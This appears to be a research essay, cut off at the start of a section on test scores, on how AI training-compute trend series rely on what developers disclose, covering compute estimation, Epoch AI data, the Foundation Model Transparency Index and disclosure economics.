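# How AI Trend Data Depend on What Developers Disclose

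## What AI trend series measure and who supplies the numbers

An AI trend series tracks one quantity over time, such as the amount of computation used to train each new AI model, so that analysts can estimate its growth rate. Published charts mostly show training compute, model size and the size of the training dataset. Researchers use these quantities to explain past progress and forecast future progress, and lawmakers have begun to write them into statutes. Most of the values come directly or indirectly from the companies that train the models.

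### Compute, parameters and tokens

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters is the usual measure of the model's size. In training, a computer feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a piece of text, about a word or less) with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Developers state the size of a training dataset in tokens.

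One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed, in operations per second.

For most language models the total follows from the other two quantities. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter (the "forward pass"). Working out how each parameter should change (the "backward pass") takes about twice as much arithmetic, another 4 FLOP. Hence the rule:

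training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Text counts twice if the model is trained on it twice. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, part of the documentation for the largest public database of AI models, gives this derivation and a correction for "mixture-of-experts" models. These models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so the formula counts only those active parameters.

Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, is a convenient example because it is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, each read once, so the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta also published the chip time, 1,720,320 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. On its *Records* page, Epoch AI multiplies those hours by the chip's peak speed and by a utilization of 40 percent (the share of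 peak speed that the run achieved) to get 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 8 percent lower.

The agreement is reassuring, but nearly all the inputs come from Meta. Anyone who downloads the file can count the parameters but cannot tell from it how many tokens Meta used or how long the chips ran. The cross-check therefore mainly shows that Meta's statements are consistent with one another.

Even a fully reported training compute total depends on counting conventions. Epoch AI counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although the 16-bit operation takes fewer computing resources. Its documentation is less clear about fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. One page defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, while another lists fine-tuning in a separate column.

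### The main public source

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, has a database of over 3,700 models from 1950 onward. Its *AI scaling* page dates the latest update to 24 November 2026. Other publications use the database, including Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey. The report takes its charts of notable models from the database and warns that it is not a census.

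Epoch AI records the values that developers publish, and its staff estimate the others where they can. They label each record by how far off it might be: within a factor of 3 ("Confident"), 10 ("Likely") or about 30 ("Speculative"), in either direction. Even with these estimates, only 64 percent of 3,731 models have a parameter count, 38 percent a figure for training compute and 15 percent a training time. These percentages include many small and old models, so they are a poor guide to the leading ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023 had a known value for training compute.

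"Notable" has a specific meaning here. To enter the database at all, a model needs reliable documentation, a learning component and an actual training run. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page then marks a model as notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
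- more than one million monthly active users;
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, normally shown on a recognized benchmark (a standard test);
- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- comparable importance in the judgment of Epoch AI's staff.

About 30 percent of the records carry the mark. The rule for applying it has changed over the years. The citation threshold was 1,000 in 2024, and Epoch AI's FAQ still gives that figure. The definition of "frontier" has also changed. The FAQ applies the word to models in the top ten by training compute at release, while the documentation of the data fields applies it to the top five.

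Secrecy affects which models are included as well as what is recorded about them. A model cannot appear if its developer never announces it, and it cannot qualify on cost if nobody can estimate that cost, though it may still qualify through its users or its test scores. This probably matters little for the most prominent systems, since companies have good reason to announce a product they want to sell, but it matters more for smaller models. In the 2025 report, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models likely to be above 10²³ FLOP, of which only 156 were notable.

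### The headline growth rate

The best-known result from the database is that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold every year. Epoch AI recommended that summary after analyzing models released up to May 2024. For all notable models since 2010, the fitted growth rate was 4.1x per year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they were released, it was 5.3x.

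The estimated growth rate depends on which models and dates are included. Growth in the top ten slowed around 2018, and the analysts estimated the rate after that at 4.2 times a year. That figure omits AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that play the board game Go and used most of their compute for simulated games. Including them lowers the preferred fit to 3.3 times a year. Varying the size of the "top" group from 1 to 20 models made little difference.

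To test the trend, the analysts projected forward from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 after a training run of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of 4 times a year predicts a largest model of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5 times a year predicts 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Epoch AI based that estimate on secondhand reports of the run's length and hardware and classes it as Speculative, so it could be wrong by a factor of 30.

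Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026, gives a headline growth rate of 5 times a year for frontier language model compute since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent interval for this rate is 4 to 6 times a year. Differences within that interval become large as growth compounds. Over six years, an annual factor of 4 multiplies compute by about 4,000, while an annual factor of 6 multiplies it by about 47,000.

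This growth is separate from that of the world's AI computing capacity, which covers all the AI chips in existence, whatever their owners do with them. Much of that capacity goes to answering users' requests. Analysts express it in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at a stated numerical precision. Stanford HAI put the total at about 17.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. The overview of the same report calls this the computing power behind notable models, so a reader could mistake its growth for that of training runs. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter, which measures new supply, has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023.

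| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, notable models | 4.1× | 2010 to May 2024 |
| Training compute, top ten models at release | 5.3× | 2010 to May 2024 |
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| World stock of AI computing capacity | 3.3× | since 2022 |
| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |

Training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while, because a developer can use a larger share of the world's chips or run them for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, larger clusters have been the most significant driver of growth in training compute since 2018, with longer training and better hardware also contributing. If the compute used in the largest runs kept growing 5 times a year and the stock of chips 3.3 times, the share of world capacity needed for those runs would rise by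 about half every year. Epoch AI expects the pace of chip production to constrain the top laboratories' growth more directly once they hold much more of the total stock.

### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

Unlike AI trend data, which depend on what developers disclose, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide comes from direct measurement by scientific institutions. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California began measuring the gas at La Jolla and the South Pole in 1957 and at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, in 1958, according to the Scripps CO2 Program's *Atmospheric CO2*. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) also takes its own measurements at Mauna Loa. The observatory there is at 3,400 meters, near the summit, where the passing air represents a very large area.

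*How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) describes the method. A pump draws outside air slowly through a small cylindrical cell while infrared light shines through the cell onto a detector. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, so less light reaches the detector when the cell contains more of the gas.

The detector produces only a voltage. To convert the voltage into a concentration, the instrument must also analyze reference gases, which are bottled mixtures with a known carbon dioxide content. Tans and Thoning report that the infrared analyzer NOAA used for many years ran on an hourly cycle, taking air from two intake lines and then three reference gases for five minutes each. Every 25 hours it also analyzed a "target gas" of known value to check for faulty calibration. NOAA has since installed a newer analyzer, but it still relies on absorption and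 constant calibration.

More than one group measures carbon dioxide, at Mauna Loa and elsewhere. Scripps collects air in flasks at a chain of stations from the Arctic to the Antarctic and analyzes it at La Jolla. It also collects flasks at Mauna Loa to check the instrument there. NOAA has made near-continuous measurements in Alaska, in American Samoa and at the South Pole too. A common scale of reference gases, described in NOAA's *CO2 Calibration Analytical Method*, makes results from different stations comparable. Tans and Thoning used independent measurements at Mauna Loa to estimate that the accuracy there is generally better than 0.2 parts per million, on a concentration that now exceeds 400. By comparison, a training compute value labeled "Confident" can be off by a factor of three.

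Carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii can be measured without the cooperation of anyone who emits it. A power company could misstate its emissions in the inventories that governments compile, but the gas would still reach that air.

A training run happens once, inside a private data center, and leaves behind only internal records and the model's parameters, which the developer may not release. An analyst who doubts a figure for the total compute used in training needs records that only the developer holds. By contrast, a scientist who doubts a carbon dioxide reading from Mauna Loa can check it against an air sample collected in a flask or a reading from another station.

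Part of the difference lies in what each series measures. Mauna Loa provides a carbon dioxide concentration for the whole atmosphere, which cannot by itself show how much any one power station emitted. A chart of training compute needs a separate value for every model, which is closer to measuring the emissions of each power station.

### How a number can still reach the public

A developer can state the value, as Meta did for Llama 2. This is the easiest way to get the number and usually the most precise, but it depends entirely on the developer being willing to disclose it, and from 2023 on many leading companies no longer were.

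Outsiders can also calculate a missing value from partial information. For example, they can estimate training compute from the parameter and token counts using the rule of six, or from the number of chips and the training time. The more inputs they have to assume, the larger the possible error, which ranges from a few percent to a factor of 30 for GPT-4.

Large-scale computing also leaves physical and financial traces, such as chip purchases, electricity use, new buildings and reports to shareholders. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the world's AI computing capacity mainly from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90 percent intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. These intervals are much narrower than those for many individual models, but a chip count covers a whole company or industry and doesn't show how much of the hardware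 was used for one training run.

Finally, a law can compel disclosure. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", and it places additional requirements on them. A developer near that threshold has to know how much training compute its model used. Whether the public also learns the figure depends on whether the law requires the developer to publish it or only to report it to a regulator.

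## What developers stopped reporting after 2023, and why

Until 2022, the companies that trained the largest language models usually published the parameter count, the number of training tokens and the training compute. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 without any of these figures, and other leading developers also stopped publishing them. By 2025, only two of thirteen major developers in a Stanford-led survey disclosed how much compute they had used for the final training run of their main model.

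### What the papers gave up to 2022

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, shows how much OpenAI used to publish. One table lists the internal dimensions and main training settings of eight versions of the model, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on 300 billion tokens. Another table shows that 60 percent of the training mix was filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and that the rest came from a second collection of web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. An appendix gives the training compute of the largest model as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, calculated by multiplying its parameter count by the number of tokens and by six, so any reader can repeat the calculation.

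The GPT-3 paper had gaps too. It named the chip, Nvidia's V100, and the cluster's owner, Microsoft, but not the number of chips or the length of the run, and it identified the book collections only as "Books1" and "Books2". OpenAI filled part of the hardware gap a year later, when it supplied its own measurements of chip speed, power draw and total FLOP for *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), which put the energy for training GPT-3 at 1,287 megawatt-hours. In 2021, OpenAI was still sharing engineering data with researchers who had inside access at Google, a competitor, and had measured Google's models themselves.

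Google published similar details. *LaMDA* (2022), about a conversational model, reports that the largest version trained for 57.7 days on 1,024 of Google's TPU v3 chips, with each chip running at 56.5 percent of 123 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying these numbers gives the paper's total of 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes how best to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens. The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, trained more than 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, using the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, was trained on more than four times as much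 text, and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks. The researchers' claim that existing models were too large for their training data relied on a table of public parameter and token counts for five leading models.

Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, was the largest of the group. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), it had 540 billion parameters and took roughly eight times as much compute as GPT-3. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog of language models, lists PaLM's data sources as web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, social media and source code in 24 programming languages. Google published these details but never released the model's parameters.

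| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA (Google, 2022) | 137 billion | 168 or 674 billion | 3.55 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.76 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | withheld | withheld | withheld |

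Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion training tokens for LaMDA, while *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 674 billion. Under the rule of six, these counts give 1.4 × 10²³ and 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a factor of four apart. The total that Google calculated from its chips falls between them. The three papers with these figures appeared within half a year. Even in the open period, analysts sometimes had to choose between conflicting figures from the developer itself.

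### GPT-4 and the reports that followed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It omits the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" but did not say which reason applied to which item.

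OpenAI clearly had the compute figure, because the same report contains a chart that shows other models' compute as fractions of GPT-4's. The chart illustrates how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of prediction error, before training finished, by fitting a curve to models that used far less compute. Readers can judge how accurate the prediction was but cannot calculate how many FLOP GPT-4 used. OpenAI also said it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, but sharing details only with advisers adds nothing to public data.

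Google's May 2023 report on PaLM 2 left out the parameter count, which the company had published for the original PaLM. By 2025, developers were releasing some reports late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Google delayed the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, which drew questions from British lawmakers, and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

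Other developers still publish the basic quantities, mostly for open-weight models. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing multilingual training data, gives parameter and token counts for more than a dozen models it uses as comparisons. They include small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, trained on 36 trillion tokens, and a small Granite 4.0 model from IBM, trained on 15 trillion. The paper calculates the compute totals itself, using the rule of six. The largest, for Trinity Large, is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half of what Google reported for PaLM four years earlier. The selection suggests that documentation is easiest to find for small open-weight models, but because it leans toward small models, it does not establish the upper limit of what developers now document.

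The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, goes further than most companies by releasing the training data and code for its OLMo models along with the parameters. IBM and Writer, which sells language models to businesses, disclose the compute and cost of their main models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gives the type and amount of hardware and the length of the training run for its R1 model, which is enough for an outsider to attempt a calculation.

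### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic record of such disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since October 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that others build products on. The team scores each company by counting how many of 100 yes-or-no indicators it meets for its flagship model. The indicators cover the inputs to a model, such as data and compute, as well as the model itself and what happens after release, including terms of use and protection for whistleblowers.

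For the third edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies for a report covering every indicator and received seven. For six more companies that they considered too important to leave out, they wrote the reports themselves from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched for material they had missed. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

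The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The table below also shows how many of the nine compute indicators each company met in 2025. These cover compute for the final run, compute including experiments, duration, hardware, hardware ownership, energy, carbon, water, and how the company divides its compute internally.

| Company (2025 flagship) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Compute indicators met, of 9 |
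|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | – | 64 | 95 | 9 |
| Writer (Palmyra X5) | – | 56 | 72 | 9 |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6) | 25 | 67–75 | 66 | 2 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 36 | 51 | 46 | 0 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 40 | 47 | 41 | 1 |
| Amazon (Nova Premier) | 12 | 41 | 39 | 1 |
| OpenAI (o3) | 48 | 49 | 35 | 0 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | – | – | 32 | 4 |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 54 | 60 | 31 | 2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3) | – | – | 26 | 1 |
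| Mistral (Medium 3) | – | 55 | 18 | 0 |
| Midjourney (V7) | – | – | 14 | 0 |
| xAI (Grok 3) | – | – | 14 | 1 |

Several of the earlier scores are calculated from the changes that Wan and colleagues report. AI21 Labs has a range because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, gives its fall only as less than 10 points. The 2025 paper gives two scores each for Anthropic (46 and 43) and Meta (31 and 28). Only 46 and 31 produce the published average.

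For trend data, the compute scores in the last column matter more than the totals. Google earned its single compute point by disclosing that it uses its own data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable models, earned none. Wan and colleagues compared their results with Epoch AI's estimates and found that the models thought to use the most compute came from the developers who disclosed the least about them. A series built on disclosed values would therefore have the least data on the models that use the most compute, which are the ones people most want to know about.

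Companies disclosed even less about their training data. Five indicators cover its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether outsiders can access it, and whether they could reproduce it. On average, the thirteen companies met 15 percent of these indicators, and eight met none. Only Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer stated the size of their data.

A developer can earn a high total score even after it stops disclosing a key figure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, told the team in 2024 that training had taken 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP on a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025 it gave neither figure for its newer model but still ranked third. Amazon gained 27 points between 2023 and 2025 without stating its training compute.

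Under the 2025 scoring rules, a company that lacks a figure can still earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has it. Wan and colleagues adopted this rule because a developer that rents its chips may not know how much energy they used. The rule is a reasonable way to score candor, but a point earned this way gives analysts no figure to plot.

### How much of the decline is real

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates the change in company behavior. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only 5 or 6 points on average, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22 and lowered the overall average by more than 8 points. The remaining 3 points or so came from the loss of five companies that had scored well in 2024.

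The questions also changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised and 9 stayed the same. The team made some of them stricter. In earlier years a company could earn a point for a very vague description of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Some of the 5- or 6-point fall may therefore come from stricter scoring, but that alone cannot easily explain why IBM gained 31 points while Mistral lost 37.

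Much of the 21-point improvement from 2023 to 2024 came from asking companies for reports. For the 2023 edition, the team relied on what companies had already made public. For 2024, it asked them to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several gave their training compute and hardware for the first time. In 2025, only 30 percent of the companies contacted sent a report, compared with 74 percent the year before. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the team compiled, partly because less transparent companies are less likely to take part and partly because companies can disclose information that no outsider could have found. Mistral's score would therefore probably have fallen when it stopped submitting reports, even if its publication policy had not changed.

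Direct comparisons of one company's answers to the same question in different years are better evidence, and Wan and colleagues give several. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. AI21 Labs withdrew the figures mentioned above. Mistral's flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one, which is a change of business strategy as much as of disclosure. Meta reported 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2024, then 7.38 million hours on H100 chips in 2025 without the number of chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial regression, but it looks like less of a loss for analysts of compute, because they can estimate training compute from total chip-hours, as they did for Llama 2, but not from a chip count without a duration.

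From 2023 to 2025, the average score of the six companies included in every edition of the index rose by about 7 points. Only Meta and OpenAI fell, going from the most transparent of the six to the least. Disclosure about compute was low in 2023, improved somewhat in 2024 when companies were asked for information, and was low again in 2025. The index has no baseline from before GPT-4 because its first edition came seven months after OpenAI's report on the model. The evidence that leading developers once published more comes from their own papers from 2020 to 2022.

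Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 came without training code. This count describes current practice well, but it is weak evidence that developers report fewer quantities than before. Releasing training code is much more demanding than stating a parameter count, and many developers who state how many parameters and tokens they used do not release their code. In the 2025 index, IBM was the only one of thirteen companies that released code others could use to train and run its model.

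### The reasons developers give

Competition is the reason companies state most plainly. Anthropic gave the index team the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying it withheld the information as proprietary to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google argued more specifically that the number of FLOP, together with the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the training data, could reveal its approach to competitors and help bad actors reverse-engineer it.

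The Chinchilla paper shows that such figures can be worth money. Earlier guidance was that a company with ten times as much compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and its dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Anyone who read the paper could train a better model for the same price without paying for 400 experiments. A company that made such a discovery today would have an obvious reason to keep it private.

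The same paper also exposes a weakness in Google's argument. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same amount of compute but were very different models. Compute depends on the product of parameters and tokens, so a rival who knew only the total could not work out how the developer had divided the budget between them. Because Google's argument is about several numbers in combination, it supports withholding some of them but is a much weaker reason to withhold the total alone. A rival could still use the total to estimate roughly how much the company was prepared to spend.

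If competition is the main motive for withholding details, developers should also become more willing to release them as models age. GPT-4's design can have little commercial value more than three years after its release, yet Epoch AI's estimate of its compute still depends on secondhand reports. Perhaps the old figure would help rivals work out the design of later models, or perhaps nobody at OpenAI has a reason to publish it.

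IBM and Writer show that a company can publish these numbers and stay in business, but they also risk less by doing so, because rivals with far larger budgets would learn little from them. IBM put the full cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run, and Writer's model cost roughly $7 million to $8 million. Both companies sell mainly to other businesses, as does AI21 Labs, and these customers may ask what went into a model before they build on it. Wan and colleagues found that the four business-focused companies earned around five times as many points on data, compute and other inputs as the rest. Four companies are a small sample, however, and one of them, Amazon, disclosed little about its inputs.

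Safety is harder to assess as a reason for withholding figures because developers say so little about how publishing them would cause harm. A detailed recipe could plausibly help a careless or hostile group build a powerful model sooner. That concern applies to training methods and perhaps to the combination of figures Google described, but less obviously to a single FLOP count. Google also told the index team that details of its data sources could help someone poison the training data by planting material on the web to alter a model's behavior. This is a valid concern about publishing a list of websites, but it doesn't apply to the number of tokens.

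Companies do disclose information in some areas where security matters more directly. Eight of the thirteen, including Anthropic and Google, describe how they protect the model's parameters from theft, and Wan and colleagues think they can do so with little or no loss of security. OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's risks alongside the report that withheld the model's size. These disclosures don't show that the safety reason for secrecy is insincere. But secrecy about compute also serves a company's commercial interests, and the two motives can't be distinguished from the public record.

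Copyright suits are a third possible explanation, though observers propose it more than the companies do. Wan and colleagues suggest that litigation discourages developers from describing their training data, and they cite Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of Bartz v. Anthropic. A published list of sources could become evidence against the company. This explanation also fits the index results, in which training data was the most opaque subject. But Google's justifications to the index team mention data poisoning and trade secrets, not lawsuits, so the motive remains an inference. Fear of copyright suits also cannot explain why developers withhold parameter counts or compute, since those figures would not show whose work a developer had copied.

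Each reason explains only part of what developers stopped reporting. Copyright best explains why they withhold data sources, competition best explains why they withhold the training recipe, and safety perhaps explains both. The case for secrecy is weakest for the compute total by itself, which is the number most trend charts need.

### The economics of voluntary disclosure

Economists have studied a simpler version of this choice since the early 1980s. In it, a firm knows the quality of its product but buyers do not. The firm can prove the quality or stay silent, but it cannot lie. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that the firm will not stay silent if proof costs nothing.

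Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. If no firm discloses its quality, buyers pay the average, 0.5, so any firm above 0.5 gains by proving its quality. Once those firms have done so, buyers know that the silent firms are between 0 and 0.5 and pay them only 0.25. Firms above 0.25 then disclose too, the price paid to silent firms falls to 0.125, and the process continues until only the very worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing. Nearly every firm therefore discloses, because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality.

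Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), added a cost. Call it c. It might be the value of what rivals learn. A firm of quality v that discloses now keeps v − c, so disclosure pays only for firms above some threshold t. Buyers work this out and pay silent firms the average of everything below the threshold, which is t/2. A firm exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two choices:

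t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c

With c = 0.2, every firm below 0.4 stays silent. A firm at 0.4 receives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it discloses and 0.2 if it does not. With c at 0.5 or more, the threshold reaches the top of the range and nobody discloses. (Verrecchia's own model used a bell-shaped distribution, and the uniform case makes the arithmetic easier.)

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Range of values hidden | Average of the hidden values | Average of the disclosed values |
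|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | – | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | below 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | below 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | below 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 or more | all | 0.5 | – |

Each increase in the cost of disclosure, c, widens the range of values that companies withhold by twice that increase, so a moderate change in circumstances can stop most of an industry from disclosing. This plausibly explains what happened in 2023. When language models were mainly research projects, publishing their details brought scientific credit and gave away little of commercial value. As they became products, c rose. The model is also consistent with the index's results for 2024. If disclosure brings a reward b, such as a better public score, the net cost is c − b and the threshold falls to 2(c − b). A request from Stanford may have raised b enough for several companies to release figures they had kept private.

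In other respects the model fits AI developers badly. It predicts that firms will publish high values and hide low ones, but the developers thought to use the most compute disclose the least about it. A fixed cost of disclosure cannot produce that pattern. A firm with a high value will stay silent while a firm with a lower value discloses only if the cost rises by more than the value does. That could be true of training compute if the largest runs contain the most valuable secrets, but it is an extra assumption, and it would reverse the bias in the table, making the disclosed values too low on average.

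The argument also requires everyone to agree on which values are good. More compute may impress an investor and worry a regulator, and a customer may prefer a model that achieved the same results with less. Buyers also have little need to judge quality by compute, because they can try the product and look at its test scores. Twelve of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index released capability evaluations, as the theory would predict for information that helps sell a product. None of them disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions, which a buyer would need to know to interpret the scores.

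Finally, Grossman and Milgrom assumed that a firm can prove what it says. Only the developer holds the records of a training run, so it could announce a false compute figure as easily as a true one. Silence therefore need not count against a company, and the pressure that is supposed to make every company disclose is largely absent.

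## How training compute is calculated when it is not reported

When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, analysts can estimate it from the chips and time used, from the model's design and training data, or from its scores on standard tests. Estimates based on chips or design are usually accurate to within a factor of three if the developer has published the inputs. Developers of the leading closed models publish few of these inputs, so analysts rely on leaks, executives' remarks and comparisons with other models, and their estimates can be off by a factor of ten or thirty.

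### Chips and time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Some developers report chip-hours or chip-days, which are the number of chips multiplied by the training time. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's documentation and depends on the number format, because a chip handles 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones. Utilization accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from each other, and is usually 30 to 50 percent in large training runs.

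Epoch AI works through the method for ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. It did not give the number format, so the analysts assumed 16-bit numbers, the likely choice for a large company in that year. The V100's peak speed is then 125 trillion FLOP/s. They also assumed a utilization of 30 percent. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the result is:

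2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI reported only the chip type and the chip time. A utilization of 50 percent would raise the total by two thirds, to 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. The developers of MedBERT, a medical model, trained it for a week on one V100 but didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's specialized matrix circuits. Epoch AI estimates that these omissions could change the result by a factor of four.

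Analysts nearly always have to assume the utilization, because Epoch AI has a value for only 63 of its 3,731 models. For Llama 2 70B, the analysts assumed that Meta's chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed, and this assumption explains the whole 8 percent gap between the two estimates described earlier. The estimates would agree exactly if the chips had run at 43.5 percent. Even a reported utilization can mislead, because some developers count all the arithmetic their chips performed and others count only the part that contributed to the finished model.

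If a developer reveals only what a run cost, analysts can divide the cost by the price of a chip-hour to estimate the chip-hours used, then calculate compute from those. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the Epoch data, lists "Cost" as a separate method. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At $2 an hour, $30 million rents 15 million H100-hours. With a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a utilization of 40 percent, that makes 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because "a few tens of millions" is imprecise, Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. The method also assumes that the developer pays something like the market price for its chips.

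### Design and data

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the count does not require a guess about utilization. The general formula is:

training compute = 3 × FLOP in one forward pass × training examples × passes through the data

The factor of three accounts for the backward pass, and for language models the formula reduces to the rule of six. For other designs, or for a more exact answer, analysts add up the FLOP in the forward pass layer by layer. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 4,000 outputs has 4 million connections. At 2 FLOP per connection, its forward pass takes 8 million FLOP.

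The documentation applies this method to the original Transformer of 2017. Its layers add up to about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token. The researchers trained it for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens, which gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The rule of six, applied to the 213 million parameters they reported, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, about 37 percent more. Part of the difference comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, which contain many parameters but need almost no arithmetic. This discrepancy is small compared with those that follow.

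For mixture-of-experts models, the calculation uses only the parameters that are active for each token. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them per token and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 40 billion × 10 trillion, or 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who used all 400 billion parameters would get 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. A developer that discloses only the total parameter count therefore omits a figure needed for the calculation.

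Operation counting is only as accurate as the parameter and training token counts it uses, as the conflicting figures for Google's LaMDA showed. Developers of closed models usually publish neither count. Outsiders can sometimes infer the parameter count from a model's outputs, speed and price, but the token count is harder to infer.

### Test scores

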